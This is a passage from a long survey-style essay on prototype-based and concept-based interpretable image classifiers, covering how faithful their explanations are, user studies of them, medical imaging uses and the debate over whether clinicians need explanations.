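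Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven collections of images and had a program lengthen the list of matches in each explanation until it was sufficient. This took an average of 239 matches for birds, 25 for cars, 78 for cats and dogs, and 288 for flowers. Only handwritten digits, with an average of 9, needed fewer than the ten matches that such explanations usually show. Misclassified images needed longer lists than correctly classified ones, with 352 matches against 217 for birds and 141 against 12 for cars. The researchers suggest that the length of the list could serve as a warning that the network's classification is uncertain.

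They also tried to shorten the lists with geometry. If a latent patch is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the second, so one listed distance limits the possible values of many unlisted ones. This helped with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, where about 9 pairs of patch and prototype replaced 41 matches. For birds, the method required more than 10,000 pairs, and for misclassified birds it required all 98,000.

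Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading. This goes somewhat too far, because their worst case lets every missing similarity vary independently, and many of the resulting combinations may correspond to no possible photograph. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) ran a more lenient check: they deleted all but the ten strongest matches and reran the classification. ProtoPNet kept most of its decisions on birds, so ten matches usually reproduce its answer but do not guarantee it. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions, and only 39% with 100 of its 202 prototypes.

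*Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the guarantee to designs that don't measure ordinary distance. On birds, the average sufficient list had 314 matches for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 95 for a version whose prototypes are bell-shaped distributions, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net benefits from having mostly zero weights and no negative ones. It did less well on flowers, where even the best method needed 103 prototypes.

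The numbers behind these averages vary widely. PIP-Net's average of 18, for example, has a standard deviation of 38, so some photographs need far more. The networks also start with different numbers of prototypes, and the researchers had not removed redundant ones, which would have shortened every list. ProtoPNet's figure rose from 239 to 314 between the two papers, so training alone may explain a difference of that size between designs, but the gap between 314 and 18 is too large to explain this way.

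### What people made of the matches

ProtoPNet's designers had run no user study. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, Grad-CAM and BagNet (a network that scores small pieces of an image separately) with nearly 1,000 people. Participants judged how similar the matched regions looked and whether they believed the prediction. In another task, they tried to identify the correct prediction from the explanations.

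Explanations made people trust the models' predictions even when they were wrong, a pattern that leads to over-reliance. People could not reliably use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Their judgements of similarity also differed clearly from the models'. Elhadri and colleagues reprint an example in which ProtoTree scored a series of matches between 0.960 and 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match, although some of the pairs may look quite different to a person.

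Davoodi and colleagues object to parts of *HIVE*'s method. *HIVE* asked for fine-grained ratings, which people use inconsistently. It hid the similarity values that the model relies on, and it showed rectangles, which can include part of the bird even when the model matched the background. It also judged prototypes by species labels, without evidence that the participants knew 200 bird species.

Their own study used simpler choices and a tighter outline around the matched region. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, admitted only those who made no mistakes on a qualifying test, and included check questions in every batch. The images showed birds, cars and seven groups of animals, such as foxes and wolves. All the networks were built on ResNet-18. These included four designs described earlier, TesNet, and SPARROW, a ProtoPNet with extra penalties meant to keep its prototypes distinct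 and narrow.

In the first task, people saw two prototypes and marked one, both or neither as good. A prototype counted as good if its outline contained only identifying parts of the subject. In the second, they saw two matches and marked those in which the prototype and the region in the new image showed the same thing. In the third, they saw the ten strongest matches for an image, each with its relative strength and a numbered class, and guessed the model's answer.

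| Design | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Model's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The damaging results are in the middle column, which covers 1,984 comparisons using ordinary photographs with no added noise. In every design, people accepted fewer than half of the resemblances on which the explanation depends. Apart from TesNet, the later designs did worse here than the original they were meant to improve.

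The high scores in the last column show only that people can follow the final sum. Participants could add up the strengths beside each class number and pick the largest total without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues had also removed every image for which the top ten matches did not reproduce the model's answer. ProtoPool failed even this limited test because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes, so participants had to keep track of three numbers per match.

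While preparing the study, the researchers came across a likely reason for the poor matches. A TesNet with only seven prototypes, one per animal group, reached about 88% accuracy although its prototypes hardly resembled the regions they matched. The network classifies a fox correctly if the fox prototype is closer than the other six, even if it isn't close. Training on labels rewards this ranking, so any visible likeness is a by-product.

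### Later studies and the designers' reply

User studies have since become more common, but few include the harder tests. *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to networks that are already trained, found that participants agreed with correct predictions significantly more often than chance. As *HIVE* showed, it is easy to get people to agree, so a test of appropriate reliance must also check whether they reject wrong predictions. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose between an explanation built from the model's top classes and one built from random classes. They did clearly better than chance on varied photographs but had more trouble with birds. Random classes make this an easy test, because a person can reject an explanation about teapots without learning how the model tells two sparrows apart.

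*DisParQ* (October 2026) more directly tests the weak point, which is the resemblance between a prototype and the image regions matched to it. Each of 120 participants answered 42 questions. Half asked whether the pictures of one prototype showed a consistent part. The other half asked participants to match a prototype to one of four regions that the model had picked out, or answer "none of the above". Participants can't solve these matching questions by adding up numbers, so they have to judge the resemblance. The median participant finished in under nine minutes, about 12 seconds per question, a pace better suited to first impressions than to careful inspection.

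Other researchers ask users to repair bad prototypes. Participants in *Personalized Interpretability* flagged inconsistent prototypes, sorted each one's patches into two groups, and judged whether the two resulting prototypes were clearer. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) planted false clues in the training photographs and asked users to remove the prototypes that had picked them up. The researchers counted 27 clear cases among 1,509 prototypes. Planted patches are easy to recognise once found, but a user may have to look through many sound prototypes first, and a cue like JPEG compression would not be visible in any of the pictures.

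Designers of these models have conceded most of the criticism. Elhadri and colleagues, several of whom build them, accept that similarity in latent space does not guarantee a faithful explanation and that nobody can say what a similarity score represents. They propose, among other things, having a language model describe each match in words, but warn that the description would reflect the language model's analysis of the patch and might have nothing to do with the classifier. They have more confidence in changing one property of the image at a time and measuring the effect on the score. They also caution that the misalignment benchmark is a proxy and may not apply to more complicated comparisons, such as those between groups of models.

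In the phrase "this looks like that", the evidence best supports "that", the prototype. After projection, each prototype corresponds to a real training image, and in the better designs people find most prototypes recognisable. "This", the matching region of the new image, was often marked in the wrong place, but better maps and modified training largely correct the error. "Looks like" failed both in tests with people and under adversarial attack, and no redesign tested so far has made the network's measure of similarity match human judgement. The sum that turns similarities into an answer is as readable as Chen and colleagues said, provided that someone reads all of it.

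## Prototype and concept models on medical images (2018–2026)

A prototype network's bad matches are harder to spot in X-rays than in photos of birds, and specialists may disagree about whether a match is bad. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which radiologists' agreement when describing the edges of breast masses ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

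Medical images differ from bird photographs in other ways too. Collections tend to be small, because labelling takes a specialist's time. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) point out that a suspicious region is small relative to the mammogram and that dense tissue can make the image hard to read. Tumours and infections can also have almost any size and outline, whereas a bird's head looks much the same in every photograph of its species. Designers have responded by showing the network where to look, letting prototypes vary in size, or replacing examples with features that have medical names.

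### The edge of a breast mass

Barnett, Schwartz and their co-authors, who include designers of ProtoPNet, first applied that network to mammograms almost unchanged. Its validation accuracy was high, but it relied on parts of the image with no medical relevance. Their redesign, IAIA-BL, classifies the margin, or edge, of a mass and then calculates the probability of cancer from the margin scores alone. The margin can be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes running into the surrounding tissue).

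The team had 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Radiologists had drawn a rectangle around each mass, so the network did not have to find it. The researchers left out 579 masses with obscured margins, which are little help in telling whether a mass is cancer, and 41 of a rare type. Together these made up more than half of the masses, and a clinician would still have to deal with such cases.

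For 30 images, a radiologist also marked exactly which parts of the margin mattered. Training then penalises a prototype for responding elsewhere. For a prototype of the image's own margin type,

penalty = √(sum of squared similarities outside the marked area)

Suppose an image has four pixels with similarities of 6, 3, 4 and 0, and the radiologist marked only the first. For a prototype of the image's own margin type, only the unmarked pixels count, so the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. For a prototype of another margin type, every pixel counts, so the penalty is √(36 + 9 + 16) ≈ 7.8. If an image has only a rectangle, the program penalises similarities outside it. IAIA-BL also averages the nine best-matching patches in a 14 × 14 grid, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the best one.

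The finished model has 11 prototypes, few enough for a clinician to read the whole scoring sheet. The team compared it on 78 test images with ProtoPNet and with an ordinary VGG-16 network explained by Grad-CAM.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Agreement with the radiologist (kappa) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Highlighted pixels that fall on the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
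| Highlighted pixels that fall on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

With so few images, the differences in AUC could be due to chance. The gain in localisation is much clearer, but training directly rewarded it, since the penalty and the measure use the same enlarged similarity maps. These maps can miss pixels that a match depends on. A kappa of 0.74 is higher than radiologists usually reach with one another, but the team trained and tested the network on the same radiologist's labels, so it could have learned that person's habits.

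The last step is a formula that fits on one line:

score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 155)/100))

A hypothetical mass with margin scores of −12, −5 and 10, in that order, has a total of 192 + 50 + 60 = 302, which gives a probability of 81%. Another, with scores of 10, −8 and −12, has a total of −152 and a probability of 4.4%. Doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the probability is above 2%, so both patients would be sent for one. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about masses at 5% and 95%, and conclude that a probability alone is of little use to a radiologist, so the description of the margin has to justify the advice.

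IAIA-BL loses little accuracy, if any, by using only the margin of the mass. On 75 test masses, it separated cancers from benign masses with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 that could use the whole image. Radiologists reached 0.91, although they were working on consumer monitors. All the patients came from Duke, and the team left a reader study for later.

### Areas that grow and shrink

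To recognise an enlarged heart, a network has to consider the whole heart, while a nodule may be a small spot. In *XProtoNet*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) therefore let the network predict an area for each prototype. This "occurrence map" gives every cell of the grid a weight between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each latent patch by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with the prototype by taking the cosine of the angle between them. For example, patches of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, 5) with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 add up to (2, 1), because the zero weight removes the third patch. The similarity between this total and a prototype of (1, 0) is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

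During training, one term makes the mapped area as small as possible, and another requires the map to move and stretch with the image. Each disease starts with three prototypes. The network scores each disease separately, so it can identify several in one patient.

On NIH chest X-rays, XProtoNet had a mean AUC of 0.820 over 14 findings. Versions with fixed patches one, three and five cells across reached 0.786, 0.792 and 0.772. In one example from the paper, the three-cell version learned a prototype that showed only part of an enlarged heart, and it gave a normal heart a similarity of 0.775 to that prototype. XProtoNet's prototype covered nearly the whole heart, and its similarity to the same X-ray was negative.

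XProtoNet did better than the three-cell version on every finding, with an average AUC gain of 0.028. Nearly half of that gain comes from hernia, where the AUC rose from 0.714 to 0.896. Without hernia, the average gain is 0.017. XProtoNet also matched the opaque networks of its time, with an AUC of 0.822 against 0.816 for a rival with the same 121-layer base.

Kim and colleagues then required the prototypes to come from inside boxes that people had drawn around the disease. Mean AUC hardly changed (0.850 with the boxes, 0.849 without, on a different division of the data). If this holds elsewhere, a hospital could require prototypes that show the disease without lowering AUC. But the network that draws the occurrence map is opaque, so a reader can see which area the map marks but not why. The experiments also used films from only one source.

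### Removing a shortcut from PIP-Net

PIP-Net first learns, without labels, which image patches belong together, and a person can try to correct the trained model by switching off unwanted prototypes. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained it on photographs of skin lesions and on X-rays of hips, ankles and other bones. It classified 94.0% of hip X-rays correctly, using an average of 7.4 prototypes per image, and 77.3% of ankle X-rays, using an average of 2.5.

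In the skin photographs, half of the benign lesions have a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do, a known shortcut that a model can use to classify them. PIP-Net learned 119 prototypes, 43 of which responded to the patches. To test whether these prototypes affected its answers, the researchers pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. They then set the weights of the patch prototypes to zero and repeated the test without retraining the model.

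| Test photographs | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant lesions | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant lesions with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign lesions with a patch | 100% | 99.9% |

The repair worked almost completely, and few methods for opaque networks offer one this simple. The model still detects skin cancer poorly, missing nearly a third of malignant lesions. Its overall accuracy is misleading because always answering "benign" would be correct for 88% of the test photographs.

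The researchers knew about the patches in advance and had outlines of them to search with, so the hip films are a better test of whether people can find a shortcut by looking. Nauta and colleagues noticed that 20 of the 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to one camera angle, which emergency room staff use for patients who cannot move and who often have a broken hip. Without these prototypes, the model gave a score of zero to about half of the films taken from that angle. Abstaining is better than guessing from the camera angle, but the model now gives no prediction for many of the patients most likely to have a fracture. Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer after removing prototypes.

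A trauma surgeon helped compare other prototypes with medical standards. The most common ankle prototype matched a recognised type of break in the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg, although the training images were labelled only "fracture" or "no fracture". A few prototypes with lower weights showed soft tissue with no apparent relevance. In the collection of mixed bone X-rays, most prototypes for "abnormal" showed metal plates, screws and artificial joints. The collection does label such images abnormal, but the metal, like a chest drain, is a sign that the patient has already been treated.

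PIP-Net did not work well on chest X-rays. When Wienholt and colleagues trained it on 14 labels, it produced meaningful outputs for only two, "no finding" (AUC 0.84) and "support devices" (0.61). A chest X-ray can have several labels, whereas the hip, ankle and skin tasks each had a single yes-or-no label.

### Measuring the prototypes on mammograms

Most medical prototype papers print a few convincing examples, but Carloni also asked an expert radiologist about the prototypes that ProtoPNet had learned from breast masses. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) concludes that the explanations agree with a radiologist's view.

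Pathak and colleagues wanted numbers for the whole set of prototypes. They used a public collection of mammograms in which specialists had outlined each abnormality and named its type, and they defined seven measures:

- **Compactness** is the number of prototypes in the model and the number active in one image.
- **Relevance** is the share of prototypes that respond to an outlined abnormality.
- **Specialisation** is how consistently a relevant prototype shows a single type of abnormality.
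- **Uniqueness** is the number of different types found, divided by the number of relevant prototypes.
- **Coverage** is the share of all known types that have a prototype.
- **Localisation** is how well the active patch overlaps with the outline.
- **Class-specificity** is how often a prototype supports the diagnosis that its type usually has.

A model with 20 prototypes, 10 of which respond to abnormalities, has a relevance of 0.5. If those 10 represent four of eight possible types of abnormality, uniqueness is 0.4, because many of them repeat each other, and coverage is 0.5. No single measure is enough, since a model with one relevant prototype has a perfect uniqueness score but covers only one type of abnormality.

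Pathak and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++, a version of ProtoPNet that also learns from a second network trained on the whole mammogram. All three were competitive with opaque networks in accuracy and better at finding the abnormal region. But the team judged the prototypes not yet good enough, because too many were irrelevant or mixed several types, and they showed too little variety. The relevance test is lenient, since a prototype passes if just one of its best-matching patches covers the centre of an abnormality, so falling short on it is a serious fault. This finding doesn't contradict Carloni's result, because one radiologist may approve of the examples shown while the model contains many others.

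### A reader study with brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as rows of wavy lines, which specialists read by eye. In intensive care, they look for seizures and related patterns that may harm the brain. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), Barnett, Guo and colleagues built a prototype network to sort recordings into six classes. They used 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients, labelled by 124 raters. On average, two raters agreed on a label only 52% of the time.

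Each prototype is a complete 50-second recording rather than part of one. The network has five prototypes for each of the six classes. It also has one for each of the 15 pairs of classes, because some recordings fall between two classes, for a total of 45. Only recordings with at least 20 expert votes could become prototypes. The network had a mean AUC of 0.91, slightly above the 0.89 of the opaque network it was built from.

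Eight people, none of them an EEG expert, completed the reader study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and every reader improved. Practice can't explain the gain, because the three readers who had help in the first session still did 20 percentage points better with it. Readers also took longer with help, 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

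The help consisted of a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes, always shown together. Someone who ignored the prototype and chose the tallest bar would also have improved, so the study measures the value of the whole system, not of the explanation alone. The readers' comments suggest that the bars mattered. One wrote that it was "useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the AI struggled most with finding comparable recordings.

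A third condition with only the bar chart would have separated the two effects. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask for this design, in which people work with and without explanations while the AI's predictions stay the same. They also want researchers to report how often users accept good advice and reject bad advice. The EEG team chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the study provides less evidence about ambiguous cases, where a reader would most need to question the network.

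Barnett and colleagues describe the explanations as perfectly faithful, but they concede that only the final steps are interpretable. A clinician still has to work out whether the network scored two recordings as similar because of the height of the waves, their spacing or something else.

### Naming the features

Features with medical names avoid that guesswork. In 2018 Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a post-hoc method that checks whether a trained network is sensitive to a concept chosen by a person. The user collects images that show the concept, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, and some random images. A program runs both sets through the network and finds the direction in one layer's numbers that best separates them. For each image of a class, it then calculates

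sensitivity = gradient of the class score · concept direction

With a gradient of (0.2, −0.1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. It is positive, so a little more of the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. If 70 of 100 images have one, the TCAV score is 0.7.

TCAV's inventors tested it on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. For the most severe grade, the concepts with high scores were largely those an eye specialist would expect. For the mild grade, a sign of the next stage also scored highly, which fitted the network's tendency to grade mild cases too severely. A specialist could therefore describe the fault in medical terms, but TCAV gives no way to correct it. Its score also measures only how often a concept pushes the prediction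 in one direction, not how strongly.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features from the image, then calculates its answer from those features alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tests the idea on 36,369 data points from a study of knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which cartilage wears away and bone changes. The models had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to describe the disease's severity. They were about as accurate as ordinary models and also predicted the features well.

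An invented case shows how a correction works. Let the model score three features from 0 to 3 and calculate

grade = 0.9 × joint-space narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.1 × hardened bone

rounded to the nearest whole number. It gives a knee 1 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 1 for hardened bone, so the result is 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2. A radiologist looks at the film, decides that the narrowing is 2 and changes that number. The result is now 2.9, and the grade becomes 3. Had the radiologist raised the score for hardened bone instead, the result would have been 2.1 and the grade would have stayed at 2.

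The difference matters to the patient because surgeons typically consider a knee replacement from grade 3, according to *Knee-xRAI* (2026), which describes another system that grades knees from named features. When its developers removed one group of features at a time, removing joint-space narrowing had the largest effect, which matches the importance radiologists give it, and removing hardened bone changed almost nothing. The developers argue that this match with clinical practice lets a non-specialist confidently trust or challenge a grade. The experiment supports the match, but it would take a test with clinicians to show whether they would challenge the right grades.

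Corrections of this kind are much more direct than removing prototypes, but someone has to label every feature in the training images. The model also can't use a sign that isn't on the list of features.

### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. This can happen because the first part of the model usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, and the second part can use the exact value.

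Suppose two hospitals send knee X-rays that all show bone spurs. The network scores the X-rays from hospital A at 0.6 and those from hospital B, where severe disease is more common, at 0.9. Both scores are correct if read as yes or no. But if the second part of the model multiplies the score by 2, the X-rays from hospital B get 0.6 more towards their grade than those from hospital A because of where they came from. The explanation is "bone spurs" in both cases. Corrections also become unreliable. If a radiologist confirms the spurs on an X-ray from hospital A by setting the score to 1, its total rises by 0.8, although the model had already found the spurs.

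The way the model is trained affects the risk. *Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a joint version, which trains both parts together to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

With a small λ, training rewards concept scores more for helping the final prediction than for matching their names. The best λ was 1 for knees but 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to see which parts of an image influenced the concept scores, and found that those parts did not correspond meaningfully to the named features. That result depends on heatmaps, which have their own faults, but it is a reason not to assume that a concept score measures the feature it is named after.

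One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the second part uses it, which removes the information hidden in the decimals but also any real information about severity. Another is to train the second part on labels that people gave, so that it never learns to exploit the network's own scores. Designers can also add missing concepts, or a separate channel for anything the list omits. The named scores are then less likely to carry hidden information, but the extra channel is opaque, and a reader has to know how much the answer depends on it.

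IAIA-BL partly remedies this by finishing learning the margins before it learns to predict cancer, so the cancer labels can't alter the margin scores. But the formula uses the raw scores, whose size could still reflect something other than the margin.

### Recent models and other hospitals

Developers have continued to adapt these designs. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, lists prototype models for COVID-19, breast cancer and dementia. *PiPViT* (2025) applies patch-based prototypes to retinal images, and *GRAPE* (2026) combines prototypes with a graph for interactive diagnosis.

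Tests at a second hospital are harder to find than new designs, but the EEG network has had one. On 1,500 recordings from 327 patients at another hospital in Boston, its mean AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. The mix of classes was very different, with 60% of the new recordings in the class "other" compared with 22% in the original data, and different experts had labelled them. A moderate drop under those conditions is encouraging for the network's accuracy. Nobody repeated the reader study there, so it's unknown whether prototypes from one hospital help people read recordings from another.

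There is no good evidence that any of these models is in routine clinical use. The studies of IAIA-BL, XProtoNet, PIP-Net and the EEG network all used stored images or recordings, and none tracked patient outcomes. Elhadri and colleagues write that other limitations would keep prototype models from being used in practice even if researchers solved the problems with the prototypes themselves.

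## The argument over whether clinicians need explanations (2019–2026)

In 2019, researchers in Toronto and at Google asked clinicians what they wanted from an explanation. The designers of heatmaps and prototype networks had mostly decided this for themselves.

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked what the clinicians would need to know about a hypothetical model. In the intensive care scenario, a model that monitors vital signs alerts the clinician to an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected. In the emergency scenario, the model ranks a patient who looks well as high risk.

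The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had driven the score, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. They also asked how certain the model was and where it falls short, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. They would accept lower accuracy if they knew why the model underperformed. Similar past patients, the closest thing to a prototype, seemed useful for diagnosis but not in an emergency. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that an explanation should affect what the clinician does next, so highlighting a patient's age doesn't help if the next step is the same at any age.

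For *Hello AI* (2019), Winter, Wilcox and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasoning behind each output. They asked about the model's known strengths and limits, its medical point of view and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared learning these things to getting to know a colleague they ask for second opinions.

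The Google team then tried to write these facts down for users and found that it lacked some of them. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report that pathologists asked how the model performed on difficult samples, such as crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled which samples were crushed. Standard accuracy figures were also of little help, because pathologists didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of case.

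The team therefore compared the model with general pathologists at each grade and turned the results into advice. They advised pathologists who were unsure between grade groups 1 and 2 to consider the model's answer carefully if it chose 1, because it could help them avoid grading the cancer too severely. Users called this the most useful part of the material. In one study, 20 pathologists graded more like specialists with the AI's help, but all of them had read the material, so the study can't show how much the advice contributed.

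The interviews covered only 31 people, and the Toronto clinicians were mostly familiar with machine learning and were thinking about vital signs, not images. What people ask for may also differ from what improves their decisions. Still, researchers can check the explanations they have built against these requests.

| What clinicians wanted to know | What a heatmap offers | What a prototype network offers |
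|---|---|---|
| Which findings produced this output | The place, but not the finding | Similar training patches, but no reason for the similarity |
| How certain the model is | Nothing | Similarity scores, which do not measure certainty |
| When the model fails | Hints of a shortcut, if someone compares many maps | Hints from odd prototypes; PIP-Net can also abstain |
| What data it learned from, and who labelled them | Nothing | A few of the training images |
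| What its designers optimised it for | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the question in the top row requires an explanation of a single output, and most of the dispute among ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists is about that question. Developers can answer the others with documentation, tests on difficult cases and a well-calibrated confidence score, none of which requires anyone to understand the network's computation.

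### Proven accuracy instead of an explanation

One side argues that clinicians can do without such an account if the model has proved itself. The argument has four premises:

1. Medicine knows too little about the causes of disease for its explanations to be reliable.
2. Clinicians are therefore right to use treatments that work in trials, even if nobody knows how they work.
3. Trials can test a diagnostic model in the same way.
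4. Insisting on an explanation can mean settling for a less accurate model, which harms patients.

It follows that hospitals should demand proof of accuracy for a stated use, and not an explanation.

History supports the first two premises. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false.

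The third premise is less secure. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs change with the scanner and the patients. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues tested did much worse in Indiana than at its training hospitals. Supporters of the validation view accept this and want developers to test a model on data from varied settings, regulators to limit it to the tasks for which it has proved accurate, and hospitals to keep auditing it.

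Few models have met that standard. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) report in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that most AI devices on the US market were allowed onto it after showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. They also compare medical AI to a drug that doctors trust because the regulator has approved it, but the comparison works only if the approval rests on similar evidence.

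The comparison with drugs also confuses how a treatment works with why a particular patient receives it. Nobody may know how lithium acts on the brain, but a psychiatrist can say why this patient is taking it. With an opaque classifier, the reason for the individual decision is missing too. The usual reply is that clinical judgement is often just as opaque. Doctors adjust treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses in ways they can't fully explain, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that influenced them. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects more of a model than of a doctor, but a clinician who doubts a colleague's opinion can ask questions and may learn something from the answers.

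Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the task and on the kind of explanation. IAIA-BL lost little accuracy, if any, by judging breast masses from their margins alone. A post-hoc heatmap does not reduce the model's accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged, so any harm it does comes from misleading the reader.

Both sides cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the network to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

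Supporters of validation respond that the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who dies under normal care. In their view, the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose, and testing it for that purpose would have prevented this. However, such a trial might have had to send asthma patients home to discover the fault, whereas a reader could find it beforehand in the model's rules. The advantage of readable rules is smaller for images, because a network that reads X-rays has no rule about asthma to find.

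### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of the validation view so far is a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest.

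Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, the system had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

For every 100 cancers that appeared between screenings in the control group, radiologists had found about 282 at screening. In an AI group of the same size, 88 would have appeared between screenings and 363 would have been found at screening. The system therefore led to about 81 more cancers being found at screening but only 12 fewer appearing between screenings. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms before the next appointment, and people still have to decide which outcome counts as proof.

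The trial supports the main point of the validation view by showing that an AI system can improve screening even though nobody can say how the network recognised a given cancer. Like a heatmap, the marks showed radiologists where to look, but not what the network had found there or why it was suspicious.

The trial doesn't show that explanations are useless. Every radiologist in the AI group used the whole system, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores. No group received a fuller explanation, which might have made the results better or worse. Screening also has a safeguard that many other uses lack. Radiologists decided which women to call back, and women who are called back have further tests before anyone treats them. A system that recommends a treatment would need its own trial and a stronger case for omitting explanations.

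### Consent, responsibility and finding errors

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) took the opposite view in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They looked at clinical decision support from the standpoint of developers, lawyers, doctors and patients, and concluded that leaving out explanations threatens core values of medical ethics.

Amann and colleagues distinguish two levels of explanation. At the general level, a doctor knows how a system arrives at its outputs, for instance from a ranking of the most important inputs. At the individual level, the doctor knows what mattered to the output for one patient. Doctors use laboratory tests with only a general explanation, since they understand the chemistry but can't explain why a particular sample gave a particular result. Amann and colleagues accept that a general explanation may be enough for some uses of AI, so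 they have to show which level each of their reasons for explainability requires.

Informed consent seems to need only a general explanation of the system. Amann and colleagues compare AI with an MRI scan, where a patient doesn't have to know every detail but should know the basic principles and the risks. They want doctors to be able to explain at least what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. Respecting a patient's values also seems to need only a general explanation. A system designed to maximise survival may suit a patient badly if they care more about avoiding suffering, but a doctor has to know the design objective to notice this, which the pathologists in the Google study also asked about.

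Responsibility does concern the individual decision. A doctor who can't assess an output may follow it to avoid blame, and will have no answer if the patient later asks why. Amann and colleagues are right that this is a bad position for the doctor. But an unfaithful explanation would only appear to improve it, because the answer it gave the doctor might be false.

Amann and colleagues' most practical argument is that when the system's conclusion differs from the doctor's, an explanation can show whether the system relied on factors that make medical sense. They expect this to work mostly for systematic errors, such as those affecting patients under-represented in the training data. Random errors are much harder to spot. The evidence for images is discouraging so far. In the test by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps were worse than the model's own confidence at separating true positives from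 false positives.

Amann and colleagues also say that explanation methods would reveal faults to developers, and cite the pneumonia model from Mount Sinai Hospital, which had learned to recognise the X-ray machine. However, Zech and colleagues found that fault without a heatmap.

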